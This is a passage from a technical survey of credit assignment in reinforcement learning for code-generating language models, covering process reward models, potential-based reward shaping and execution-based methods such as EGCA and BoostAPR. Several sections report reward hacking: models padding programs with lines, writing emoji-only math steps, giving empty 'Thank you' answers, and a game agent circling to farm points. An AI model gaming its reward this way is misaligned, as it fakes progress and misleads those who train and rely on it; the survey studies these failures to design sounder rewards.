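The PRM consistently helped on answers of more than 100 tokens, but its effect on shorter ones was neutral or slightly negative. Lines in the PRM's training data averaged about 13 tokens, so 100 tokens is roughly eight lines, and `count_pos` is well below that. Dai and colleagues suggest that the policy already explores short programs well, and that on these the PRM acts like a biased score for the whole program. However, longer answers tend to belong to harder problems, and the comparison does not separate length from difficulty.

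Ye and colleagues ran a much smaller experiment with PRLCoder, whose PRM learned from altered lines of correct solutions. They trained CodeT5+, a model with 770 million parameters, on 400 short problems from MBPP. Their PPO reward combined the PRM's line scores with a drift penalty and did not use test results. After reinforcement learning, pass@1 rose from 18.0% to 18.7%, and pass@80, the chance that at least one of 80 programs passes, rose from 60.3% to 63.8%. The test set had 100 problems, so the gain was less than one problem for pass@1 and three or four for pass@80. On HumanEval, pass@1 rose from 12.5% to 13.6%.

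The gains in PRLCoder were also larger for longer programs. Pass@80 rose from 50.0% to 59.6% among problems with the longest reference solutions, and from 67.9% to 69.0% among those with the shortest. But judging by how the group scores combine into the overall figures, the longest group contained only about 16 problems. The 9.6-point rise therefore amounts to one or two problems, which is weak support for the pattern that Dai and colleagues found.

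### How policies pad their programs

Dai and colleagues divide the sum of the line scores by the number of lines because the sum alone rewards length. If a typical line scores +0.9, six lines score 5.4 and sixty score 54, so a policy can raise its reward by adding lines the program doesn't need. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the general problem that bonuses given at every step can favour longer attempts or delay the end of the task.

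In mathematics, adding rewards for each step made one model much less accurate. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. Its reward was the correctness of its final answer plus the sum of the scores that a process reward model (PRM) gave its steps. The model learned to write long series of steps that contained only one word or an emoji. The PRM gave each of these steps about 0.1 to 0.2, so every extra step raised the total. One answer collected about 146, while five perfect steps would have earned 5. The model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. With final-answer rewards alone, it rose to 30.6%.

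After the division, lines that are easy to write still raise the average. Take a failing six-line program whose first line scores +1 and other five lines score −0.8 each. The sum is −3 and the average is −0.5. Under the basic labelling rule, a comment before the first mistake gets +1 because it leaves the program as recoverable as before. Six such comments would raise the average to (−3 + 6)/12 = +0.25. Dai and colleagues labelled comments 0 to prevent this.

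A neutral label reduces the benefit of comments but does not eliminate it. Six comments that score 0 leave the sum at −3 but double the number of lines, so the average improves from −0.5 to −0.25. Multiplied by λ, the penalty shrinks from 0.125 to 0.0625, and more comments bring it closer to 0. Padding lowers a positive average, so it helps only programs with a negative one, which the PRM is supposed to discourage. Leaving comments out of the line count would solve this.

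The PRM's neutral scores are also only predictions. In the password program, the PRM gave −0.08 and −0.17 to the two opening lines that were not code, although both were labeled 0.

Executable padding is harder to rule out. An unused assignment such as `a = 0`, placed before the first mistake, leaves the program recoverable and so earns +1 under the labelling rule. Six such lines would raise the example's average to +0.25, as the comments did before they were labelled neutral. But the division limits the benefit, because no amount of padding can raise a failing program's line rewards above 0.25. Dai and colleagues do not report how often their policies padded programs, before or after the fixes.

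### Rewarding the change in a score

Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem long before they trained language models with PRMs. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept crashing and catching fire and didn't finish the race, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributed the behaviour to faulty *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn.

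Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, had already worked out how to add such rewards safely. Their method assigns each state a number, its *potential* Φ, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is the change in potential:

added reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards and equals 1 when there is no discounting. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this addition never changes which policies are best. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best.

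Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the result with a bicycle. Every move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal raises the reward for a forward move to +2 but leaves a backward move at −1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1 each time, and enough repetitions earn more than reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each position, a backward move loses the 3 that a forward move gained, and the round trip totals −2, as it did without shaping. The slides quote a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalizing it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

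A policy writing a program cannot collect reward by circling back to an earlier state, because every token makes the program longer. It could instead pad the program with extra lines, but potential-based shaping prevents this too. If the potential is the PRM's score for the program so far and γ = 1, the changes in score add up to the last score minus the first, however many lines the policy adds.

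The guarantee also requires the potential to be zero once the program is finished. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states this condition for any task of finite length. Suppose the PRM gives the problem statement 0.6 before any code exists. For the faulty `count_pos`, with its three scores of +1 and three of −1, the changes are +0.4, 0, 0, −2, 0 and 0, so only line 4 is penalized. Resetting the potential from −1 to 0 at the end adds 1, for a total of −0.6. For a correct version with +1 on every line, the changes are +0.4 and then five zeros, and the reset subtracts 1, so the total is also −0.6. Since shaping adds the same amount to both programs, only the test result determines which earns more.

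*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes the same pattern for proofs, with a positive reward for valid steps, a negative reward at the first error and no reward afterwards. The paper presents this as a model of good credit assignment but claims no guarantee, because the true chance of success from each step is unknown.

The guarantee has a drawback for problems that the policy never solves. If all programs for a problem fail, their shaped totals are identical, so every advantage would still be 0 if GRPO were applied to those totals. Dai and colleagues' reward distinguishes between failures, giving `count_pos` 0 and a program that is bad from the first line −0.25, but only because it changes the objective. Shaping instead alters how fast and where credit flows, as *TACO* (2026) puts it. In PPO, the −2 at line 4 can influence early updates, before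 the value model has learned to predict it.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but adds the potential to its initial value estimates. Given the same experience, both make identical updates. Wiewiora proved this for Q-learning, an algorithm that chooses actions directly from its value estimates, and noted that the result extends to related methods. The proof does not cover PPO, which trains a separate policy, but the comparison helps to explain Dai and colleagues' two uses of the PRM. Starting the value model from the PRM resembles shaping and leaves the objective unchanged. Their line rewards add up the PRM's scores rather than the changes in those scores, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply to them.

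Systems that do reward changes often also depart from the theorem's conditions. *TACO* trains tool-using agents and rewards the change in an estimated score across a tool call. Because it applies this reward to whole attempts and normalizes it within a group, the paper presents the theorem as an argument for the method's soundness rather than a guarantee. *Length Value Model* (2026) points out that the standard proof assumes a fixed potential, a condition that a PRM retrained alongside the policy would not meet. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the proof to potentials that change over time, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* cautions that the extension also requires a specific structure and does not cover arbitrary changing bonuses.

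### Progress and the worst step

Later work on language models also rewards changes. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that a step's reward should be the change in the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer. It measures this chance by having a separate model, the prover, continue the solution from before and after the step. The choice of prover matters here for the same reason it matters for prefix labels. With a prover that always repairs `>=`, line 4 of `count_pos` would show no loss of progress. According to the paper, even provers weaker than the policy can improve it substantially. When used to guide a search for answers, verifiers trained to predict progress were more than 8% more accurate than reward models for whole answers. *SHAPE* (2026) also rewards gains in potential between segments of a solution, with a discount that depends on each segment's length to penalize long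 segments.

Gao and colleagues tried a different subtraction, called Delta. A step's reward is its own score minus the next step's score, the reverse of the order in potential-based shaping, and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer. The differences again cancel, but the sum from any earlier step onwards is that step's own score. Extra steps at the end therefore add nothing to the total. A second method, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with 0, so steps that score below the threshold are penalised and the rest earn nothing.

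Both methods stopped the collapse. When always choosing the most probable token, the model scored 30.3% on MATH with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% for final-answer rewards alone. The best result is only 0.8 percentage points above final-answer rewards, so most of the benefit came from stopping the PRM from doing harm. The paper's tests on artificial solutions also cast doubt on simple length normalization, because a solution padded with enough repetitions of its last sentence scored higher than the original.

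*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum with a minimum, so an answer is worth as much as its worst step. Each step up to and including the worst gets that lowest score as its return, and later steps get 0. In `count_pos`, lines 1 to 4 would each get −1, and lines 5 and 6 would get 0. This rule doesn't penalize the lines after the mistake, but it penalizes the correct lines before it as much as the mistake itself. The next table applies the different rules to the padded program from above, again with a starting potential of 0.6 and a reset to 0 at the end.

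| Failing program | Sum | Average | Sum of changes | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original six lines | −3 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| With six comments at 0 | −3 | −0.25 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| With six harmless lines at +1 | +3 | +0.25 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

Padding a program with extra lines cannot raise its minimum line reward. But using the minimum would fit poorly with Dai and colleagues' neutral label, because a single comment would lower the minimum of an otherwise perfect program from +1 to 0.

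Cheng and colleagues trained models on math problems with a PRM based on human step labels. When they summed the PRM's scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score over five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30. The model had learned to write only preliminary thinking, which the PRM rated highly, and to leave out the solution, where it risked mistakes. Dai and colleagues' reward creates a similar incentive on hard problems, where a good opening can earn more reward than an attempt to finish.

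With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The best saved version of the model averaged 49.3, compared with 48.3 for a model trained only on checked final answers, and it reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many steps. At step 270, however, the policy began to exploit the PRM in another way, by giving empty or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you." The PRM scored these highly because it judged each step without information about whether more steps would follow. This happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

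Adding checked answers for a tenth of the training problems prevented that failure and raised the average to 53.3. Nearly all of this further gain came from one benchmark of 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%; the other four changed little. The finding that a small share of checked rewards kept training stable is more dependable than the gain in the average. Dai and colleagues' reward has a stronger safeguard of this kind because it includes a test result for every program.

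A model can exploit a PRM whose weight is too high even when the outcome is also checked, as *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found with agents that edit video. With a fixed weight on step scores, the step rewards kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agents kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. On one type of task, the agent trained this way improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 for training on outcomes alone.

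## Using execution to find the lines responsible

A policy can exploit a PRM's line rewards. It is safer to keep the program's overall reward and change only how it is divided among the lines. When a program fails its tests, most of the penalty goes to the lines that probably caused the failure. The evidence comes from running the program, which provides error messages, a record of which lines ran, and the values of the variables at each point. If the wrong line is penalized, training gets noisier, but the program's total reward stays the same.

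### Error messages and lines that never ran

When a Python program crashes, the interpreter reports the line where it stopped. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses these reports to penalize single lines. It keeps CodeRL's grades for the whole program and adds a penalty of −0.3, with the type of error determining where it applies. For an undefined name, an index out of range or a division by zero, the penalty applies only to the reported line. For a timeout or runaway recursion, it applies to the whole program, because the problem usually lies in the overall logic. Bad indentation and unclosed triple quotes get no extra penalty, because their causes are too varied to locate.

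A penalty on one short line would have little effect compared with a grade that applies to every token. The training software therefore multiplies the penalty by the length of the program divided by the length of the line. In a 30-token program, a penalty of −0.3 on a five-token line becomes −1.8 per token. The line's total is then −9, the same as a penalty of −0.3 on all 30 tokens.

The line where a program stops is not always the line that needs to change. When line 2 of `count_pos` is `total = 0`, the program crashes at `n += 1` in line 5, so line 5 gets the extra penalty even though the mistake is in line 2.

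The line penalties had a small effect. Liu and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model and tested it on the 5,000 APPS test problems. Imitating correct solutions gave a pass@1 of 1.30%, whole-program grades raised it to 1.37%, and line penalties raised it to 1.41%, a final gain equivalent to two problems. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the line penalties raised the share of problems solved at least once from 18.3% to 19.3%. In a separate comparison with a larger model, the full method reduced the share of programs that crashed but increased the share that ran and failed a test. Liu and colleagues concluded that the method helps more with crashes than with logic errors.

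*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used execution to find tokens that could not have affected the test result. In one of its examples, a test input ran only 75% of a correct solution. The rest was in branches that the input never reached, so the test result is not evidence about it. The method leaves such tokens out of the update. If the only tests for `count_pos` were `[-4, -7]` and `[]`, line 5 would never run, so its tokens would be left out.

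StepCoder also uses a curriculum in which the policy first completes the end of a reference solution, then writes more and more of it. On a cleaned version of APPS, plain PPO scored 31.7%. Ignoring unexecuted code raised the score to 34.6%, the curriculum alone raised it to 35.5%, and the two together raised it to 36.1%. Ignoring unexecuted code therefore added 2.9 percentage points by itself but only 0.6 on top of the curriculum.

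Neither method can find the mistake in `count_pos`. The function never crashes, so the interpreter reports no line. All six lines run on the failing test, `[0, 5]`, so no line can be excluded from the penalty. Every token gets the same penalty as before. This kind of failure becomes more important as models improve, because better models write fewer programs that crash.

### Comparing a run with a correct program

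EGCA, the method in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026), runs each such program alongside a correct solution and looks for the first point where the two differ. It changes how GRPO distributes a program's advantage and needs no value model. It requires a reference solution for every training problem, but the policy is not trained to imitate it.

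First, a language model reads the problem and the reference solution and writes a list of constraints, such as which data structures a solution may use or how fast it must run. The training software adds the list to the prompt so that the policy's programs tend to resemble the reference. A program's reward is the fraction of tests it passes, or 0 if it breaks a constraint.

The software then sorts each program into one of four groups. The percentages are averages over training.

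1. **The program does not compile or it crashes (8%).** The whole advantage goes to the code that the error message points to.
2. **It breaks a constraint, or its structure differs too much from the reference (12%).** The advantage is the same for every token.
3. **It passes every test (45%).** Again, every token gets the same advantage.
4. **It runs and resembles the reference but fails a test (35%).** The software looks for the first divergence.

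For the fourth group, the software runs both programs on the input of the first test that the program fails. It divides each run into blocks of code, an average of about 12 per program, and records the variables after each block. The first divergence is the earliest block after which the two records differ. The tokens in that block share the program's advantage equally, and all other tokens get 0.

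If a 60-token program has an advantage of −0.5, spreading it evenly gives each token about −0.008. If the whole advantage goes to the six-token block containing the first divergence, each token in that block gets about −0.083, ten times as much, and the other 54 get zero. The total is −0.5 in both cases.

Here is the comparison for `count_pos` on `[0, 5]`, with a reference that differs only in having `>` in line 4.

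| Point in the run | Faulty program | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| After line 2 | n = 0 | n = 0 |
| After line 4, with x = 0 | n = 0, condition true | n = 0, condition false |
| After line 5, with x = 0 | n = 1 | n = 0 (line skipped) |
| After the loop | n = 2 | n = 1 |

The variable `n` first differs after line 5, although the fault is in line 4. Evaluating `x >= 0` changes no variables, so comparing variables cannot detect the mistake until line 5 changes `n`. If each line is its own block, the whole penalty falls on `n += 1`, which is correct, and `>=` stays as likely as before. The penalty reaches `>=` only if one block contains both lines or the record includes which branch the program took.

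Kumar and colleagues use a second language model to read both traces and choose the block, because matching the traces mechanically does not reliably lead to the fault. One of their examples has the same bug as `count_pos`, a `>=` that should be `>`, in a function that finds the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence. On `[1, 3, 3, 5]`, the function returns 4 instead of 3. The method places the divergence where the function compares the two 3s and penalizes the code containing the operator. The loop indices and list elements shown for that step are the same in both programs, so these values alone would not reveal the mistake.

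The first difference can also be harmless. Suppose a program starts with `n = len(xs)` and subtracts 1 whenever `x < 0`. It has the same bug, since it should also subtract 1 for each zero, but its `n` differs from the reference's as soon as line 2 has run. The program might well pass the similarity check because its structure is close to the reference's. The language model then has to identify counting down as a valid approach and look further on for the bug.

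### How much the location matters

Kumar and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder and measured pass@1 on HumanEval and MBPP. Before this training, it scored 78.6% and 65.4%.

| Where the advantage goes when a program runs but fails | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens equally (GRPO) | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| A random block that ran | 79.6% | 67.1% |
| The last block that differs | 80.2% | 67.5% |
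| The first block that differs (EGCA) | 82.1% | 68.9% |

EGCA beat GRPO by 3.1 percentage points on HumanEval, or about five problems, and by 1.5 points on MBPP, but training took 18% longer. Some of the gain may come from the constraints, which the GRPO baseline did not use. Choosing the first divergence rather than a random block raised the score by 2.5 points on HumanEval, or about four problems, and by 1.8 points on MBPP. This comparison is more informative because it changes only the location. The results are consistent with location mattering, but the paper reports no variation between training runs, and a difference of a few problems could easily be chance.

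EGCA also beat the 78.7% and 67.0% listed for StepCoder's method of ignoring unexecuted code. Dou and colleagues had published those same scores for their full method, which includes the curriculum, so this comparison may not isolate the effect of ignoring unexecuted code.

The result depends heavily on which model finds the divergence. The scores above are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in that role. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, EGCA scored 78.9% on HumanEval and 66.1% on MBPP, both slightly below plain GRPO. With the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 83.7% on HumanEval but only 67.8% on MBPP.

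Kumar and colleagues use the small model's result to argue that the policy is not simply absorbing the locator's coding ability, but the result is weak evidence for this. The small model scores 70.7% on HumanEval when it writes code itself, and the policy it helped to train scores 78.9%, but the policy had already scored 78.6% before training. The 7-billion-parameter locator did produce a gain, but it scores higher than the policy on HumanEval, at 84.8%. Training the policy directly on a teacher model's code lowered its score to 60.9%, which is better evidence against copying.

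EGCA can also reinforce a mistake when a failing program outscores the rest of its group. Suppose `count_pos` passes three of its four tests and the other three programs in the group earn 0. The mean reward is about 0.19, which gives `count_pos` an advantage of about +0.56. EGCA assigns all of this advantage to the block where the program goes wrong, so the update makes the mistake more likely. GRPO would also reinforce the mistake, but it would spread the increase over the correct lines as well. Kumar and colleagues don't discuss this case. It was probably uncommon in their experiments because nearly half of the programs passed every test, which raises the mean.

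The method is also limited by its reliance on a reference solution, which programming contest problems usually have but many real tasks lack. A correct program can also take a different approach from the reference solution. If the constraints require a loop, a correct one-line version of `count_pos` that uses `sum` gets a reward of 0. Kumar and colleagues say that such cases appear to be rare in their data and suggest skipping the constraints for any program that passes all its tests.

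### Dividing a patch's reward among its edits

*BoostAPR*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, assigns credit using a model trained on stack traces, which list the function calls in progress when a program failed. It does not compare each program with a reference. The policy reads a bug description and the relevant code, then writes a patch, which specifies lines to delete and lines to add.

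One reward model scores the whole patch, and a second, the allocator, scores each edit, meaning an unbroken run of added or deleted lines. The training software converts the edit scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of edit i = exp(sᵢ / τ) ÷ sum of exp(sⱼ / τ) over all edits j

Here sᵢ is the allocator's score for edit i, and the temperature τ controls how unequal the shares are. Each token in an edit receives the patch's score times the edit's share, divided by the number of tokens in the edit. Unchanged lines and file headers receive nothing. The last token of the patch may also get a penalty for bad formatting.

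Suppose a patch has two edits that score 1 and 0. With τ = 0.5, the exponentials are about 7.4 and 1, so the shares are 88% and 12%. If the whole patch scores 0.6, the first edit gets 0.53 and the second 0.07. Raising τ to 2 would change the shares to 62% and 38%.

Since no share is negative, the allocator cannot reward one edit and penalize another in the same patch. It can only give a harmful edit less of the reward. If the patch's score is negative, the edit the allocator rates highest gets most of the penalty, the opposite of what the designers intended. Negative scores should be uncommon, because the first model's targets give credit for a patch that applies cleanly and for each test it passes, and subtract only a limited penalty for size.

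The allocator learns from patches that the software has already tested. Every edit in a successful patch counts as a positive example, including edits that had nothing to do with the bug. For failed patches, the labels come from three sources, and people checked 50 labels from each.

| Situation | How the software labels the edits | Share of labels | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace shows which test assertion failed | Edits on the path to the failure are negative, others neutral | 62% | 82% |
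| There is a trace but no clear assertion | Edited functions that appear in the trace get lower scores | 27% | 64% |
| The patch could not be applied | All edits get the same label | 11% | 94% |

Training then raises the allocator's scores for edits from successful patches above its scores for the edits it has learned to blame.

A stack trace does not include `count_pos` when the function's only fault is a wrong return value. If a test contains `assert count_pos([0, 5]) == 1`, the function has already returned 2 by the time the assertion fails, so the call chain contains only the test. A trace includes the faulty function when the error occurs inside it or inside something it called. For a wrong return value, the software has to rely on weaker evidence or leave the edit neutral.

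### Gains from line-level credit in repair

The policy in *BoostAPR* was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model. Adding the allocator raised the share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from real Python projects, from 38.3% to 40.7%, or 12 more bugs. On Defects4J, a set of 835 bugs from Java projects, the share rose from 19.2% to 24.8%, or about 47 more bugs, although all the training data was in Python.

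The evidence for the Python gain is reasonably good. Across three training runs, the scores were 38.3% ± 0.3 without the allocator and 40.7% ± 0.5 with it. A single run is less convincing. In one, the allocator led to 30 new fixes and 18 losses, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The paper reports 4.9%, which does not match the usual two-sided test on these counts.

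The allocator also speeds up training. With it, the policy reached 38.3% after about 200 steps instead of about 300. The allocator raised GRPO's score on SWE-bench Verified by a similar amount, from 36.1% to 38.4%, so the benefit does not depend on PPO.

The allocator added 2.4 percentage points, but most of the improvement over the original model comes from other parts of the training. The model started at 17.8%. Training it to imitate a stronger model's successful repairs raised this to 23.4%, and reinforcement learning with a single score for each patch added another 14.9 points.

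Better labels would probably help. The allocator added 3.6 points on the 312 bugs similar to training cases with direct trace evidence, but 1.1 points on the other 188, where the similar cases had only heuristic labels. Giving extra weight to 80 human labels raised the overall score from 40.7% to 42.1%.

BoostAPR's score for a whole patch is a prediction, like a PRM's line scores, so the policy can learn to exploit it. Errors in BoostAPR's allocator are less dangerous than errors in that score, because the allocator only divides the score among lines. EGCA keeps the test result in its reward and uses a learned model only to decide which parts of the code get the credit.

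### Choosing how much code shares the credit

*BoostAPR* also compares units for dividing the reward. A hunk is a section of a patch that can contain several nearby edits and the unchanged lines between them.

| Unit | SWE-bench Verified (Python) | Defects4J (Java) |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens equally | 37.6% | 17.8% |
| Hunks | 39.1% | 21.3% |
| Statements | 40.3% | 22.1% |
| Runs of edited lines | 40.7% | 24.8% |

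Hunks may be too coarse because a useful edit and a harmful one in the same hunk can get the same credit. Spreading the reward over all tokens is worse still, since much of it goes to headers and unchanged lines. The row for this method does not test whether scoring each token separately would work, because every token gets the same amount.

Lines outperformed statements by only two bugs in Python and by about 23 in Java. Finding statements requires a parser for the programming language, which can fail on a malformed patch, while lines can be identified in any patch. The advantage of lines therefore seems mainly practical, since a statement is often a more natural unit of meaning.

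The "lines" in this experiment are edits, and one edit can be a block of several consecutive lines. When Ye and colleagues compared blocks with single lines on a different task, single lines did not do better than blocks.

The allocator's temperature controls how unevenly it divides credit among the edits. The default of 0.5 gave the best score on SWE-bench Verified, 40.7%. A temperature of 0.25, which makes the shares more unequal, lowered the score to 39.4%. A temperature of 2, which makes them nearly equal, lowered it to 38.6%, close to the 38.3% without an allocator. Strong concentration is useful only if the allocator usually ranks the right edit first. On held-out patches, it ranked the right edit first 67% of the time and in the top three 84% of the time.

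### Rewards for predicting what code will do

Execution can also provide verifiable rewards at several points in a program. An ordinary line of code has no stated correct result to check against, so researchers ask the model to predict the values a program will produce, and the interpreter checks each prediction exactly. This rewards the model directly for understanding code and only indirectly for writing it.

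CodeRL+ (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which comes from a different group than CodeRL, mixes such questions into ordinary training. It uses programs from the policy's own failed attempts. The policy receives a program, an input and a list of variable names, and predicts the final value of each variable. Its reward is the fraction it gets right. For `count_pos` on `[0, 5]`, the final values are x = 5 and n = 2, so a policy that answers x = 5 and n = 1 gets 0.5. It has predicted what the function was meant to do instead of what it does, which is the same confusion that produces the bug.

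These questions make up 40% of each training batch once enough failed programs are available. The rest are code-generation prompts, which use the ordinary outcome reward. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model trained with CodeRL+ scored higher on three benchmarks than one trained with GRPO.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | CodeRL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 88.4% | 87.2% | 90.9% |
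| LeetCode | 50.6% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 34.3% | 35.4% | 36.9% |

The gain was much larger on a test of predicting what programs return, which is closer to what the extra questions teach. The score there rose from 66.0% with GRPO to 85.0%. Jiang and colleagues also tried asking only about a program's inputs and outputs, and the results were worse on every type of task, so questions about intermediate variables seem to teach the model something more. Using a random mixture of correct and failed programs also gave lower scores than using failed programs, apparently because the questions were too easy.

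In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, CodeRL+ scored 81.6% on HumanEval, one problem behind EGCA. The two methods could complement each other, since CodeRL+ teaches the policy how code behaves and EGCA changes which of the policy's tokens receive credit.

*StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks predictions at several points during a run. A language model inserts print statements into an existing program, usually after important assignments, after loops and before the function returns. The policy must explain each step and predict what each statement will print. Running the program gives the correct outputs, and each prediction receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

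Their version of GRPO compares the predictions that different rollouts make at the same print statement. A correct prediction also gets a bonus, which grows with the share of later predictions in the same rollout that are right. If half are right, the bonus is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which the software multiplies by 0.3 before adding it to the advantage.

On CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, a model rewarded only for the final answer predicted 66.3% of the intermediate values correctly. Rewarding each step raised this to 80.7% and raised accuracy on the final answer from 84.5% to 91.6%. The first model often reached the right answer after incorrectly describing what the program did, much as the math models did when trained only on final answers.

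Part of the benefit depends on the model writing out its predictions when it answers. Without the inserted print statements, average accuracy on CRUXEval fell from 91.1% to 84.8%, slightly below the 86.0% of CodeReasoner, an earlier model trained with rewards only for final answers.

To keep the traces short, the method allows no print statements inside loops. In `count_pos`, it could print `n` after line 2 and again after the loop, but the second value is just the function's output, so the trace wouldn't show when the function wrongly counts the zero.

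The gains in writing code were smaller. Training raised the model's score from 88.4% to 90.1% on HumanEval, from 83.5% to 85.0% on MBPP and from 18.2% to 19.4% on LiveCodeBench. The paper does not report code-writing scores for the version trained only on final answers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from checking each step.

### Credit for code behind successful actions

For an interactive web page, a record of what worked may be more useful than an error message or a failed test. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write such pages, mostly small games, in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*. An automated agent clicks, types and plays in a browser for up to eight turns. A model that can read screenshots judges whether each action worked, and these judgments are used to score the whole page.

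During each action, the browser records its JavaScript call stack, the list of functions running at that moment. The training software keeps the stacks of successful actions and finds the tokens of each function in those stacks. The innermost function has depth 0, the function that called it has depth 1, and so on. A token that belongs to several of these functions gets the smallest of their depths.

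The software then gives each token in a recorded function a weight of 1 + 0.5 × 0.9^depth if the page did better than the others in its group, or 1 − 0.5 × 0.9^depth if it did worse. The innermost function therefore has a weight of 1.5 on a better page and 0.5 on a worse one. Tokens outside the recorded functions have a weight of 1. Finally, the software rescales the weights so that the average advantage stays the same.

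If a page has an advantage of −1 and half of its tokens belong to innermost functions of successful actions, rescaling gives those tokens −0.67 each and the others −1.33. The working code still receives a penalty, but half as much per token as the rest.

Wang and colleagues do not trace failed actions to code, because the cause may be missing code. If pressing the space bar should make a character jump but the page has no code for that key, no function caused the failure, and any function that did run might be unrelated. EGCA can handle some missing steps by comparing the program with a reference, but a game usually has no single correct version.

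Adding this form of credit raised the average score on a benchmark of small games from 70.3 to 75.3 out of 100. The score for how well the games worked rose from 58.2 to 63.2, and the score for their appearance rose from 82.3 to 87.5. The improvement in appearance is hard to explain from the method alone, since much of the code for a page's visual design never appears in a JavaScript call stack. On a benchmark of ordinary websites, accuracy barely changed, rising from 56.8% to 56.9%.

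The clearest benefit was faster training, which needed about 1.84 times fewer steps to reach a comparable reward. On the benchmark of ordinary websites, the model reached 56% to 57% accuracy at step 30 with call-stack credit and at about step 70 without it.

Call stacks record execution exactly, but another model labels which actions succeeded. If it labels a failed action a success, the software gives extra credit to the functions behind the failure. The page's overall reward also comes from learned judges, so the method assigns credit more precisely but doesn't make the reward verifiable.

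*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes a training environment that checks a page against a list of requirements, records evidence for each one the page does not meet, and marks the code that may be responsible. Since one behaviour can depend on several parts of a page, the environment then adds related code, such as the enclosing function, the functions it calls and other places that read or write the same variables. For example, if the space bar does nothing, the search can lead to the code for other keys, where the missing instruction probably belongs. A wider search is more likely to include the fault, but it also marks more correct code.

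## Partial credit for each test passed

EGCA and BoostAPR rely on learned models to decide which code receives credit. Rewarding a program for each test it passes needs no such model, because the software only has to record each test's result instead of a single overall pass or fail. This is the densest signal that tests alone provide, but it scores the whole program, not individual lines.

Suppose that four rollouts for the counting problem all fail. Their pass-rate rewards average 0.375.

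| Program | `[3, -1, 2]` | `[-4, -7]` | `[]` | `[0, 5]` | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `count_pos` with `>=` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0.75 | +0.375 |
| Always returns 0 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0.5 | +0.125 |
| Returns the list's length | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| Correct `>`, but starts from `n = 1` | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 | −0.375 |

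GRPO would learn nothing from these programs under the outcome reward. The pass rate gives each program a different advantage, but the update also makes the faulty `>=` more likely.

The last row shows a more basic problem, which is that a pass rate can be a poor measure of how close a program is to correct. The program in that row is one character away from correct, but it gets the lowest reward because it returns one too many for every list. The program that always returns 0 gets a positive advantage.

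### How easy tests outweigh hard ones

The mix of tests matters too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRPO*, trace one bias to the way group-based training computes advantages. Let wⱼ be the weight of test j, and let pᵢⱼ be 1 if program i passes that test and 0 if it fails. The program's reward is the sum of wⱼpᵢⱼ over all tests. Averaging over the group replaces each pᵢⱼ with ρⱼ, the share of the group's programs that pass test j:

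mean reward = sum of wⱼρⱼ over all tests

advantage of program i = sum of wⱼ(pᵢⱼ − ρⱼ) over all tests

Easy tests have a high ρⱼ, so when there are many of them, they make up most of the mean. A program then has to do well on the easy tests to reach an advantage of 0, and passing one hard test may not make up for failing a few easy ones.

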